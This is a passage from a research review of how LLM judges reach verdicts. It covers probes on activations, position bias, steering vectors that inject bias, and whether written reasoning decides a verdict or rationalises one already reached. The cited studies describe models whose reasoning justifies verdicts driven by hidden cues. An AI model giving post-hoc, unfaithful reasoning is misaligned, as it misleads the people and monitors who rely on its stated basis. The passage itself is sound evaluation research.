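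Two providers ran gpt-oss-120b with the same prompt and without random sampling, and the model's verdicts differed on 22% of 279 claims. If a test counts changed verdicts and uses repeats of the unchanged prompt to measure how often they change by chance, those repeats therefore have to run on the same system as the test.

### Information that the verdict leaves out

Instead of changing the text, researchers can look inside the model. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, asked whether a judge that gives a wrong verdict lacks the information for the right one. Their main test is the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark whose designers made the worse answer look better, for example by making it longer. They ran 50 judges with open weights and trained probes on the judges' activations, using human labels of which answer was better:

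| How the preferred answer was chosen | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict, averaged over both answer orders | 0.456 |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| A probe on the judge's activations | 0.846 |
| The same kind of probe, after removing surface features | 0.686 |
| The same, trained on shuffled labels | 0.507 |

The judges did worse than chance, while a probe trained on the same judges' activations was right 85% of the time. Much of that gap comes from the benchmark's design. The shorter answer is the right choice 80% of the time, and a probe trained on the labels can learn this. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before training the probe. The probe then scored 0.686, which is the better measure of how much information about quality the activations contain,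 and is still well above the scores for the verdicts and the control.

They separate three claims that are easy to run together:

- **The information is decodable.** A probe can predict the human preference from the activations. The figures above establish this.
- **The activations influence the verdict.** Changing them changes the verdict.
- **The judge used the information.** The judge relied on what the probe found when it reached its verdict.

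For the second claim, Mukherjee and Sitaram ran each of 41 of the judges on a pair of answers in both orders, copied activations from one run into the other, and checked whether the verdict flipped. Copying typically began to flip the verdict about 58% of the way through the model's layers, but the verdict became readable only at about 91%. They also found a small set of components that carry part of the position bias. Switching these off reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen components.

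They say they haven't established the third claim. A judge's activations might register that essay A's cost figure is wrong even though the judge picks A for its length. A probe would find the error, and copying activations at that point would change the verdict, even though the error played no part in the original decision. The interventions don't rule this out because they changed whole sets of activations, or the parts related to position and length, and didn't test what the judge did with the information about quality.

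These experiments also provide little evidence about written reasoning. Mukherjee and Sitaram took each verdict from the judge's probabilities at the point of decision, and they describe no stage at which the judge first reasons in writing, even for reasoning models such as QwQ-32B. An appendix table gives a figure of about 0.80 for "CoT pre-commit", but with too little detail to interpret. The results therefore show that an immediate verdict can leave out information the model has, but not that the verdict would still leave it out after written reasoning, which might lead the judge to use that information.

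On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, the activation probe reached only 0.548, about the same as the verdict's 0.545. Judges that reason first, such as JudgePanel, do much better on this benchmark. Perhaps the probe had little to find because the judge hadn't yet worked through the problem. A simple probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, but the result fits the view that on such pairs the reasoning produces the basis for the verdict.

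### Activations just before the verdict

In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) had judges write brief reasoning and then a confidence score before giving a verdict. They trained a probe on the judge's activations immediately before the verdict to predict whether it would prefer the other answer if the order of the two answers were reversed.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen pair that flips than to one that doesn't. Chance is 0.5. The baseline in the table combines the judge's stated confidence, its verdict probabilities, the lengths of the answers and its choice:

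| Judge | Pairs that flip | AUROC, probe | AUROC, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 0.640 | 0.578 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 0.762 | 0.668 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 0.850 | 0.776 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 0.621 | 0.508 |

These pairs came from JudgeBench. The probes also worked on MT-Bench without further training, with AUROCs between 0.685 and 0.853. Repeating 100 pairs in the same order changed no verdicts, so the flips weren't random.

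After a judge has finished reasoning, its activations still contain clues that position matters to its verdict, and its stated confidence doesn't fully reflect them. The probe may be detecting something less specific, such as how close the two answers are. Shaik and colleagues claim only that the information is decodable, not that the judge uses it. They didn't test whether someone could predict the flips by reading the judge's reasoning. They also didn't compare activations from before and after the reasoning, which could have shown whether the sensitivity to position was there from the start.

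Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, went from predicting a bias to producing one. Their judges scored single answers from 1 to 10. The researchers added irrelevant cues, such as a note that "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful". Negative notes about other reviewers' opinions lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points. Xu and colleagues compared the activations with and without each cue and found a direction, v, along which the cue tended to shift them. They then added a multiple of this direction to the activations h at one layer:

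$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

With a positive α, the judge scored a clean answer as if it contained the cue, and with a negative α, it scored an answer with the cue almost as if the cue were absent. Random directions of the same size changed the scores by less than a tenth as much. The original directions also helped predict which answers would lose points on three new benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that read only the text.

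This is good evidence that a bias can act through a judge's activations without appearing in anything the judge writes. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the cue normally works through this direction alone. They also searched for the strength that moved the scores most while keeping the output valid, so the size of the effect shows how much the direction can move the scores, not how much it usually does.

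In the steering experiments, the judges gave a score without reasoning first. In a separate check without steering, they still penalized negative cues when prompted for a chain of thought. It would be informative to steer a judge before it starts to reason and then read what it writes.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied reasoning models that decide whether to call a tool. A probe could often detect the decision before the models had reasoned, and steering reversed it in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. When steering changed the decision, the models' reasoning often justified the new one.

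### Three remaining hypotheses

A judge may start undecided and reach its verdict through the reasoning it writes. Alternatively, it may lean toward a verdict before it writes anything and use the reasoning to defend it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls an answer that a model has settled on before reasoning a "pre-committed answer".

Replacing the written reasoning can't show whether the judge originally used it to reach a verdict or to justify one it had already reached. If the verdict depends on the text, it will follow the replacement in either case. The difference lies in the judge's state before it writes.

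If a probe could predict a judge model's final verdict from its activations before it wrote the first word, that would weaken the idea that the written reasoning determines the verdict, but only in some cases. When one essay is plainly better, an early leaning and honest reasoning will both favor it. The test is more informative when a label has created the leaning. If steering the activations to remove that leaning changed both the verdict and the argument for it, the reasoning would appear to defend a verdict the model already favored. Na's early probe readings are the closest evidence of this kind for judges, but they can't show whether the probe detected a verdict or an obviously harmful request.

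The idea that reasoning only defends a verdict the judge already leans towards would be wrong if a step in the reasoning often made judges abandon their leaning, and they returned to it when researchers removed that step. Results on mathematics and code already count against this idea as a general account. When Jayarao and colleagues turned thinking on, their judge changed many of its verdicts, mostly for the better. But the verdict with thinking off is only a rough substitute for an early leaning, which they did not measure.

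A third possibility is that the judge's early leaning settles the easy cases and the reasoning settles the hard ones. This fits the existing results best, including the near-zero effect of thinking on easy chat pairs. This explanation would be wrong if resampling changed as many verdicts on easy pairs as on hard ones, or if an early probe predicted verdicts equally well on both. Researchers could test it by sorting pairs by difficulty before repeating Na's experiment.

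Pairs can be difficult to judge for different reasons, though. Two proofs are difficult to compare when the judge has to find an error, and reasoning can settle which is better. If the choice is between two short stories that are about equally good, a slight bias from a label or from the order of the stories may decide the verdict.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports similar evidence from question answering. Models with strong prior beliefs mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, but unfaithful reasoning was more common when their beliefs were weak.

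If judges also work this way, reasoning before the verdict should reduce a misleading label's influence much more when they judge proofs than when they judge stories. An equal reduction on both would be evidence against this hypothesis.
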